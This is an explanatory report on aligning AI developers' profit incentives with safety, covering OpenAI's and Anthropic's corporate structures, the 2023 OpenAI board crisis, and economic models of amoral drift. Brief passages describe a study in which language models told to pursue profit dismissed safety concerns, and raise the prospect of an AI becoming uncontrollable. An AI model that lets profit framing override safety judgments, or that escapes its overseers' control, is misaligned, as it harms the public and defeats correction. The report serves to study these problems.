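# Aligning profit incentives with AI safety

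## What is the proposal to make AI safety profitable?

The proposal is to make the safer course the more profitable one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models cost so much to build that independent developers depend on investors, who expect a return. People who worry about the dangers of AI have long feared that pursuing that return will crowd out safety. Some developers have responded by adopting legal structures that let safety override profit, but supporters of the proposal expect commercial pressure to win in the end.

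### Capital, externalities and the public benefit corporation

Around 2019, when Dario Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI were measuring how models improve with more data and computing power, training a model cost $1,000 or $10,000. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, said in early 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the group had expected models to keep improving up to a training cost of $10 billion each, a scale the industry was by then approaching. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), says OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019. By December 2024 it had raised $6.6 billion in what Fortune (2024) called the largest venture capital round in history, and it was already looking for more. OpenAI said in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors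 at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness."

Anthropic's bills are even larger. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the disclosure document a US company must publish before selling shares to the public. It had raised $141 billion so far, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An amended S-1 listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, identified the mismatch between these long-term commitments and customers who can leave at any time as a threat to margins. The company is in no immediate trouble (Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand and a positive cash flow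 for the first half of 2026), but it cannot let sales fall for long. It has also had public shareholders since November 2026. They valued it at about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day's trading and at nearer $1 trillion soon afterwards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

Investors' demands would matter less for safety if companies paid for all the harm they did, but often they don't. An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's activity that falls on others and does not enter the firm's accounts, such as the harm from factory smoke. The private share of harm is the fraction that the firm itself pays for, through lost sales, fines or legal damages. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile, Perrigo quotes Amodei describing the problem in terms of "people outside the market transaction who didn't consent to that transaction."

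The size of the private share depends on what goes wrong. Product safety means freedom from failures that a customer or user would notice and mind, such as false advice, data leaks or toxic output. Customers who encounter these faults in a company's chatbot can complain and stop paying. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, mostly to people who are neither customers nor investors, so a model that poses it might still satisfy its paying customers. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave the example of a model that would let an unskilled person do weapons work that now takes a doctorate in virology. He guessed that such a model, without safeguards, could raise the number of people capable of that kind of destruction from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions.

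Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. This imbalance is not a sign of bad faith, because securities law calls for roughly that emphasis. Harm to outsiders matters to a shareholder only to the extent that it costs the company money.

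US companies can take outsiders into account by becoming public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's business took this form in its 2025 restructuring. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and against the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference in an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, their duty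 to shareholders would have obliged them to sell, because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

This corporate form lets directors forgo profit and gives them wide discretion over when to do so, but it does not make safety profitable. It may even raise the cost of capital. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's status could lead some investors to discount its shares.

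### Tallarita's argument

The proposal is that private governance of AI safety has its best hope, "if such a thing is achievable at all," in "an alliance with the profit motive." It is one of five lessons that Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor of corporate governance, drew from the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman in November 2023, he returned within about a week, and Tallarita's article appeared early the next month. Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, summarised the lessons. The other four are that a company serious about a social purpose must constrain both its investors and its executives, that even inventive structures will struggle to contain the profit motive, that directors need positive reasons to pursue the social goal because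 independence alone gives them none, and that boards should include people who see AI's risks differently from its developers.

As a chain of premises, the argument runs:

1. The pressure for profit on an AI developer is strong and persistent.
2. Structures that resist this pressure do not hold, because people and money go around them or stay away from them.
3. Institutions can change which conduct is profitable.
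4. Therefore anyone who wants private companies to make AI safe should work on what is profitable, in preference to walling the companies off from profit.

The second premise has the fullest support. Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for the online law journal Jotwell in 2024, reports two mechanisms. The first is that a charter cannot stop a company's talent and knowledge from moving to a company without such a charter. OpenAI's investors had no formal say over the nonprofit board, but Microsoft, the largest of them, was ready to hire Altman directly, which Tallarita likened to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. The second is that even if lawyers wrote a perfect contract that kept a developer from ever putting profit first, investors would prefer rivals that stayed vague on the point, and the developer would fall behind for lack of money. Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi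 Zingales call the tendency of market pressure to make companies shed their social commitments "amoral drift," and Tallarita knew of no corporate planner who had found a fully effective defence against it.

The third premise is the most important, but it has weaker support than the others. In Gatti's account, Tallarita thought that keeping the profit motive held more promise than trying to curb greed and ambition, but offered no overall roadmap. It is also unclear who is supposed to make safety profitable. The proposed "alliance" is private governance in the full sense if companies can do this themselves, but regulation that works through prices if only legislators can. Gatti drew a different conclusion from the same difficulties. Because executive pay still rewards shareholder value above everything else, and attempts to tie it to social goals have struggled, he would have companies write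 more specific obligations into their contracts until someone finds a better way to reward managers.

Tallarita warned of a limit to his own proposal, drawing on the theory of incomplete contracts. No contract can foresee every situation, so corporate governance gives someone residual control, the right to decide what happens to an asset when something unforeseen occurs. That works for factories and patents, but Tallarita asked what happens "if the AI becomes uncontrollable." The board might still hold every legal right over the system and be unable to switch it off. He concluded that good corporate governance "can help in the transitional phase," and that governments would have to impose extraordinary legal controls like those they use against nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

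This warning is aimed at boards and is less directly about incentives. A company that stood to lose a lot from an uncontrollable system would have a reason, before control ever failed, not to build one. But that reason exists only if the company expects to bear the loss, and it would bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe.

### Four versions of the proposal

People who say that safety should be profitable have at least four different mechanisms in mind.

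The simplest version of the proposal is that safer products win customers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money." Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credited the company's focus on safety with helping it win large corporate clients. On its face, this incentive covers only product safety, since customers pay for what they notice. For it to cover catastrophic risk too, the two kinds of safety must overlap. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* uses the term "alignment windfall" for a safety method that also makes a better product. One of its examples is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which may help with debugging as well as with spotting deception. But Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's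 interpretability work had no commercial value for about its first four years. A developer guided by sales alone would have had little reason to begin it.

Anthropic's better-known claim is that a cautious leader can force its rivals to copy it, which the company calls a "race to the top." Amodei explained the idea to Perrigo using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For AI developers, betrayal means cutting corners to move faster. If the market rewards a developer for doing this whether or not its rivals are careful, all of them will do it, including those who would prefer a careful industry. Amodei wants to change the payoffs so that being careful is the better choice. A successful and visibly careful company would show customers, staff and regulators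 that developers can afford to be careful, and those that lagged behind would lose business or reputation.

The main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge to test models for dangerous capabilities and to apply stricter safeguards as those capabilities grow. According to Amodei, the other companies all followed within a few months, but the critical essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months to publish its own framework. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators, rather than Anthropic's example, could have pushed all the developers towards similar documents. Publishing a policy also costs little. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that what the companies had set up "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive." The record supports the claim that a leader can spread a practice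 that costs little, but it doesn't show whether rivals would copy an expensive one.

The race to the top also depends on someone rewarding careful companies. For years, recruits partly did this, because researchers were scarce and could choose an employer whose caution they approved of. *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, an essay by the investor mhdempsey, predicts that this influence will weaken as capital replaces labour in AI development. Anthropic still stands by the race to the top. In November 2026 a spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "to make safety something on which AI companies compete."

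Another version treats safety as a product. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, uses the slogan "make safety profitable" for his venture fund, which backs start-ups that build safeguards for other firms. This approach doesn't require AI developers to care about safety, as long as someone will pay for protection. Ralston concedes that the profit motive alone is unlikely to solve the most serious dangers, including misaligned systems.

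Finally, law can make harm expensive for the company that causes it. Of the four mechanisms, only law can charge a company for harm to strangers without waiting for a customer to object. Liability makes the company pay after the damage is done. Licensing works beforehand, because a company earns nothing from a model that a regulator keeps off the market. *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls for legal requirements of this sort as a minimum standard for competing companies. Strine (2025), writing on companies' use of AI, likewise stresses that external regulation remains important. Amodei has moved in the same direction. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that transparency about safety practices is no longer enough and calls for compulsory third-party tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed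 up the other dangers. Government could block a model that failed. He adds that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need even stricter rules, a comparison Tallarita made in 2023.

### The case that profit is the danger

Opponents accept Tallarita's first two premises but argue that they undermine his proposal. If the pressure for profit overcomes every structure meant to restrain it, they see no reason to expect it to promote safety reliably. The danger comes from the systems' capabilities, which are also what customers pay for. A developer that makes its products pleasant and reliable sells more of them, raises more money, and trains a more powerful model next, so on this view success at product safety increases catastrophic risk.

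Anthropic's own plans give the argument some support. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the company's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes from the document that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed." Adler is reporting opinions, which don't establish how likely that outcome is, but they do mean that the developer with the strongest reputation for caution has lost the trust of some of the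 people best placed to judge it.

Profit can also distort what a company learns about its own risks. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that developers have an economic reason not to study or publicise findings that would hurt sales or attract regulators. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) adds that when a failure involves several interacting AI systems, nobody can tell who is at fault, so no single company gains much by working on the problem. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), researchers had language models judge documents in a simplified corporate scenario. Any instruction to pursue profit, however mild, made the models more likely to dismiss safety concerns in borderline cases, while an equally forceful instruction to pursue safety produced no shift. Each trial used only one document, which is much simpler than the work of a real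 firm, but companies are starting to use AI for such judgments.

Competition makes these problems worse. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safe AI may bring some profit if the market or the fear of regulators demands it, but predicts that the race between developers will distort how they weigh that profit. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, accuses the companies of having stalled meaningful regulation for years. If he is right, the objection also applies to the legal version of the proposal, because profitable companies can influence the laws that would make them pay for the harm they cause. Anthropic is a partial exception, having supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

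The objection is weakest against product safety, where customers can and do punish failure. It is strongest against the hope that customers or imitation will deal with catastrophic risk unaided, which Tallarita and Ralston both say they do not expect. Opponents differ on what to do instead. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* called for OpenAI to keep a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. The obvious reply is Tallarita's second premise, that money will flow to a developer without such a duty. That reply no longer applies only if every developer has to accept the same terms, which no company can arrange by itself.

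## Why do governance structures struggle to restrain the profit motive?

Tallarita took the idea of amoral drift from a model by Hart and Zingales in which almost nobody is greedy. Their 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, showed how a company can end up doing harm even when its shareholders would rather avoid it.

### How amoral drift works

The company in the model can follow a clean plan or a dirty one. In Hart and Zingales's example, the clean plan makes $100 of profit and harms nobody. The dirty plan makes $150 but does $60 of damage to people outside the company, so society as a whole gains only $90 from it. Each person puts some weight on damage to strangers, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (it counts as much as their own money). Hart and Zingales write this weight as λ and assume that it matters only when the person feels responsible for the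 decision. To someone who does, a plan is worth:

profit − λ × damage

A sole owner is clearly responsible. If she gives the damage a weight of 0.9 relative to profit, the dirty plan is worth 150 − 0.9 × 60 = $96 to her. She refuses it because she would earn $100 without it. The break-even weight is the extra profit divided by the damage, 50/60, or 5/6.

Now suppose she sells the company to thousands of small investors who all share her weight of 0.9, and read the dollar figures as amounts per share. While investors expect the clean plan, a share is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 to anyone who will sell. He adds that once he has a majority he will force out the remaining holders at $110. (Hart and Zingales describe the bid in algebra, and these prices are only an illustration.) Each investor faces these payoffs:

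| | The bid fails | The bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| She sells | $120, and she can buy back in at $100 | $120 |
| She keeps her share | $100 | $110 |

Selling pays more in both cases. Her concern for strangers barely affects the choice, because her few shares will almost never decide whether the bid succeeds. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, the damage counts for only 0.9 × 60 / 10,000, or about half a cent, in her decision, against a gain of at least $10. So everyone sells, and the bidder adopts a plan that each of them would have refused as sole owner. He makes at least $30 a share.

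No conscientious buyer will take over the dirty company to clean it up, because she would pay $150 for each share and the share would then be worth $100. However much she cares, she would rather someone else took the loss. An unrestricted takeover market therefore turns clean companies dirty and doesn't turn them back.

A shareholder vote can turn out differently from a takeover bid, even with the same shareholders. A shareholder's vote changes what she earns only if it decides the result, so she need only consider that case. She then compares $96 with $100, as the sole owner did, and votes for the clean plan. An investor who sells to the bidder, by contrast, collects her extra $10 or $20 even when her sale doesn't decide the outcome. The result of a vote depends on the median shareholder, so the dirty plan would still win if most shareholders cared little about strangers.

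A weight of 5/6 is high for the median shareholder, but the threshold falls as the harm grows. If the dirty plan did $6,000 of expected damage a share for the same $50 of extra profit, any weight above 1/120 would be enough. By this arithmetic, shareholders who believed a plan carried a catastrophic risk would vote against it even if they cared only slightly about outsiders. The same shareholders would still sell to the bidder, because the damage would count for only 54 cents in that decision.

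Takeovers like this are now difficult in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it hard to force out the last holders at a price well below the bid, and companies have adopted "poison pills", defences that in practice make a bidder win a vote first. Hart and Zingales concede the drift may be weaker than it was. They think some of it persists because directors and fund managers wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value. Martin Shkreli cited such a duty after his company, Turing, raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold. In their view, he could have refused to raise it without fearing a lawsuit.

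The model's assumption that people feel no guilt about harm they didn't decide on is also open to question. To support it, Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which 10% to 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might call. This is weak evidence about shareholders, but they also observe that many socially minded people hold shares in tobacco and gun companies.

Competition can lead more shareholders to vote for clean production, because it can reduce the profit they give up. Suppose a clean product costs $8 to make and a dirty one $5. At a price of $10, going clean costs the shareholders $3 a unit. If rivals drive the price down to $7, a clean company has to close, but its shareholders give up only the $2 a unit that the dirty method would have earned. Hart and Zingales are less confident about a company with a single dirty rival. If the company goes clean,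 the rival may take the whole market and do more damage than the company would have done. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do bad things that others would do anyway. One answer is Anthropic's apparent position that it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

A founder who wants to keep a company ethical can hold most of the votes through a special class of shares, write a mission into the charter, give a block of shares to a charitable foundation, require shareholder votes on policy, or appoint like-minded directors who choose their own successors. Hart and Zingales had doubts about written missions, because courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions. They also thought that self-perpetuating boards suited charities better than companies, where such a board would leave nobody able to remove incompetent managers. OpenAI built something close to a self-perpetuating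 board.

### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit directors held the formal power. They had no duty to make money, and investors could not vote them out. Investors had also agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in, but this cap was loose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calculates that it would have allowed Microsoft $1.3 trillion in profit on its $13 billion investment.

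On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that 700 of the 770 employees threatened to accept. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says that Altman returned four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

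OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and nobody had to break or amend a rule to undo their decision. But if they had insisted, they would have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing. Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut the company off from its servers.

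*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both companies weakened ordinary shareholders, who posed little threat at a private company, but gave shares to "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who have a stake in future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. An employee on a plain salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, because she may lose her job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds. Shares give her a large part of the gain, and an AI developer's staff risk little if the gamble fails because other companies are eager to hire them. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and were considering valuing the company's equity at zero. Altman returned, and by February 2024 employees had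 sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

The OpenAI employees' threat to leave differs considerably from Hart and Zingales's basic takeover model, but it closely resembles one of their variations, in which a bidder will buy only if he gets a majority. That condition creates two stable outcomes. Shareholders all sell if they expect the bid to succeed, and all keep their shares if they expect it to fail. Similarly, any OpenAI employee who stayed while the rest left would have owned part of a company worth very little. Once most employees had said publicly that they would leave, even one who sided with the board had a reason to join them.

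The chapter acknowledges that its account of motives is speculative. Staff may have been loyal to Altman or unpersuaded by the board's explanation, and either would have led to the same threat. The board's motives are just as uncertain. Fried and Reiter write that it acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons", while Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed its decision to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that profit overrode safety on a particular question, but much better evidence about who could overrule whom, because the board would have faced the same threat whatever its reasons.

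OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left legal power with its nonprofit and defined that power more precisely. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the equity in the new public benefit corporation. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Fried and Reiter add that the directors must ignore investors' interests when deciding safety and security matters.

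These powers are considerable, but the foundation has put all but one of its directors on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the other as an observer without a vote. Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

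The agreement may not be permanent. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify it if the structure depressed the company's valuation when it went public. The restructuring also did not change what employees and suppliers stand to gain. To address this, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that developers give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals over, typically, three years, and fewer if it has accidents. This is close to Tallarita's idea of an alliance with the profit motive, applied inside the firm. But somebody has to measure safety, and companies that tie executives' pay to social targets tend to set targets that the executives nearly always reach. A three-year award also does little to discourage work whose dangers will take ten years to appear.

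The chapter also suggests that the company pay suppliers and staff in cash raised through unusual kinds of debt. One is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. Another is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's stake. Both depend on lenders who will accept a poor return for the sake of safety, and according to the chapter, there are probably too few of them. Like Tallarita, the chapter argues against relying on private arrangements to deal with a serious threat.

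### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter are as worried that a board like OpenAI's might be too aggressive as they are that it might be too timid, which is critics' usual fear. They use the term "mission guardians" for people who are not chosen by investors but may sacrifice profit for a company's mission. Fried and Reiter argue that because these people do not answer to investors and gain nothing personally from judging well, they can hurt the business and defeat their own purpose at the same time.

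The main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that a group of independent directors would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their holdings in Unilever, an activist investor intervened, and Unilever's chief executive resigned. Unilever lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

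The directors of Ben & Jerry's wanted to end sales of its ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, but their effort led to the sales becoming permanent. In 2022 Unilever, the parent company, overrode them and gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there indefinitely. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly wiped out the investors. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the most safety-oriented researchers, later left to found competitors.

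Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, the third being Anthropic, so two failures are a high proportion of a very small sample. The share price of a company the size of Unilever can also fall for many reasons. The twenty quiet years at Ben & Jerry's are some evidence that guardians can work. When a guardian's objections lead to a private compromise, there is no public record, so the visible cases are bound to be the failures. In both failures, the guardians took a drastic public step against people who could retaliate. OpenAI's safety committee can now take the smaller step of holding back a single model, which seems less likely to provoke a mass resignation than sacking the chief executive.

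### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust?

Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure because it included what they call a kill switch, which would allow a large enough majority of stockholders to terminate the Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. The switch would discourage the trustees from going too far and let investors remove them if they did. It would also give investors the final say. Anthropic's stock market listing in November has changed the distribution of votes since Fried and Reiter published in May 2026.

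The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect four of its seven directors through a single Class T share. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Four of the trust's five seats are filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair; the others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

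For general shareholder votes, Anthropic created another special share, Class F, which belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes and no right to profits. The founders use it to elect the other three directors. Public investors buy Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, and partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes. Anthropic warns Class A holders in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders cannot agree, however, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic rights and vote only on limited matters.

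Under this arrangement, the bidder in Hart and Zingales's model could not take control, because someone who bought every public share would still be in the minority. The arrangement also rules out the remedy they favour, because public shareholders could not vote through a cautious policy either. It puts seven people in roughly the position of the sole owner, who knows that the decision is hers. The model predicts that the founders will refuse a profitable but harmful plan if they care enough about outsiders, but public shareholders cannot make them refuse it if they don't.

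The trust has less control than its four board seats suggest. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), it has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of the four seats was empty in early October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with the chief executive entitled to break ties. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic can also claim an exemption from some Nasdaq rules, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

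It is hard to establish who can end Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The lawyers who designed it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the stockholder majority needed to act against it would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. Three years later, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into common stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops presumed that the provision for overriding the trust was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

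Since the listing, the founders can probably overrule the trust if the employees join them. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 this way, though he gives no threshold or procedure to support this. His reading is consistent with Stokel-Walker's report that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties. Outside investors could once have hoped to assemble a supermajority of their own, but they now generally cannot win a shareholder vote that the founders oppose. Because the trust agreement is still private, outsiders cannot rule out that investors keep some version of their old right.

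If Mowshowitz is correct, the power to abolish the body that guards Anthropic's mission has passed from investors to the founders and staff. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identified employees with shares as the main threat to a developer's mission, and Anthropic's employees now appear to have a formal say in that decision. The founders also have money at stake, since each owns about 240 million shares, or around 1.4% of the company by Lichtenberg's figures. But each has pledged to give away 80% of that holding, and a founder who gave away 98% would still have a say over the controlling vote. The pledge and the lasting say over that vote make the founders less dependent on the share price than most chief executives.

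The balance will shift again as the founders leave. Their share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report published by KSL. The filing also provides for the possibility of the trust's share ending. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but a trust would no longer choose any of the directors.

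### What the structures have changed

Defenders of these arrangements can cite a failed takeover bid. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and Altman immediately turned it down. Unlike Twitter's directors, OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders to whom it owed the best price. It is unclear whether the refusal made anyone safer, since OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons for not wanting to work for Musk.

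OpenAI's nonprofit status also changed the restructuring. The state attorney general can sue the directors of a charity who neglect its purpose, so officials had leverage over OpenAI that they would not have had over an ordinary company. Earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement offered stronger protection. On this evidence, the structure did restrain the company, but a public official had to enforce it.

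No such official oversees Anthropic's trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue the trustees. They might sue trustees who harmed the business, but they would have little reason to sue trustees who allowed something profitable and unsafe. The trust's visible acts so far are appointments. Two of the directors it chose, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. A board can influence managers without using its veto if they drop plans they expect it to refuse, but outsiders cannot count those plans.

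The listing does weaken Tallarita's argument that investors will desert a company that puts its mission in writing. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control before it went public, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, and new investors then bought shares that gave them almost no say. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, and Lichtenberg cites figures showing that since 1980 such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors evidently accept founders they cannot remove when they expect those founders to make them money, but they have yet to show that they will accept guardians of a company's mission who cost them money.

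The governance structure with the longest record is ownership or control by a charitable foundation, as at the brewer Carlsberg. Such companies are common in parts of Europe but have been rare in the United States since the 1970s. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises research that found them fairly profitable, and scholars credit them with resisting short-term pressure and keeping to their founders' purposes. They seem to do better when the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers and think of themselves as the owners. OpenAI has little of this separation, because its two boards are nearly the same. Anthropic's trust is more separate, but according to the chapter, trustees on one-year terms are unlikely to come to feel like owners. The trust also receives no income from its share, whereas a foundation like Carlsberg's relies on the company's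 profits.

These companies show that a business can prosper for a long time under owners who are not trying to maximise its value. They are weaker evidence that such owners would give up a great deal of money to protect strangers. A brewer also does not have to keep raising as much capital as a frontier AI developer, and it does not depend on a few hundred specialists whom its competitors would hire immediately.

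## What do liberal constitutions and markets show about harnessing self-interest?

Tallarita proposes working with the profit motive instead of relying on mission guardians to resist it. This approach has a long history. Several eighteenth-century writers doubted that a country could count on good rulers or generous merchants, so they looked for arrangements under which selfish people would serve others anyway. Tallarita placed his proposal in this tradition in an article for the website ProMarket about Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. He quotes James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, on making ambition counteract ambition. He closes with the French political philosopher Montesquieu, who thought people were fortunate when their passions prompted them to be wicked but their interests did not.

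The two quotations support different policies. In Montesquieu's case, the person who might do harm gains by behaving well, which is the idea behind making safety profitable. In Madison's, someone else gains by stopping that person. Most of the ProMarket article is about Madison's kind of check. No contract can settle every decision in advance, so a developer's mission depends on its directors' character, which outsiders can hardly judge. Tallarita would therefore give outsiders legal powers to enforce the mission and strong incentives to use them. He admits the problem may be insoluble and offers the idea as a stopgap while governments work out what to do.

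### Rival offices

Madison published *The Federalist 51* in February 1788, while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution. He wanted to keep Congress, the president and the courts from taking over one another's powers, and he thought written limits were not enough. He proposed giving the officials in each branch both the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so. A senator, for example, has such a motive because he becomes less important if the president takes over the Senate's work.

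Madison therefore argued that the people in each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the people in the others, and should not depend on them for their salaries. He thought the legislature would inevitably be the strongest branch, so he favoured dividing it into chambers elected in different ways. He thought the president needed a veto but distrusted an absolute one, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. Fried and Reiter have almost the same fear about mission guardians.

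AI developers meet Madison's conditions only in part. OpenAI's two boards have nearly the same members, so they hardly have separate wills. Anthropic's trust and the company's founders elect different directors, which is closer to what Madison had in mind. Still, the trustees have no financial stake, which makes them hard to buy but also means they lose little beyond some reputation if the company outmanoeuvres them.

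Madison gave another reason to distrust bodies like the trust. He called a power independent of society, such as a hereditary or self-appointed ruler, a "precarious security" for a minority against an unjust majority, since the ruler might side with the majority or turn on everyone. Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors, are a small, private example of such a power. Madison preferred a large republic with so many competing interests that a majority would rarely unite around anything unjust. He ranked all these devices below elections, calling dependence on the people the "primary controul" on government and the rest "auxiliary precautions".

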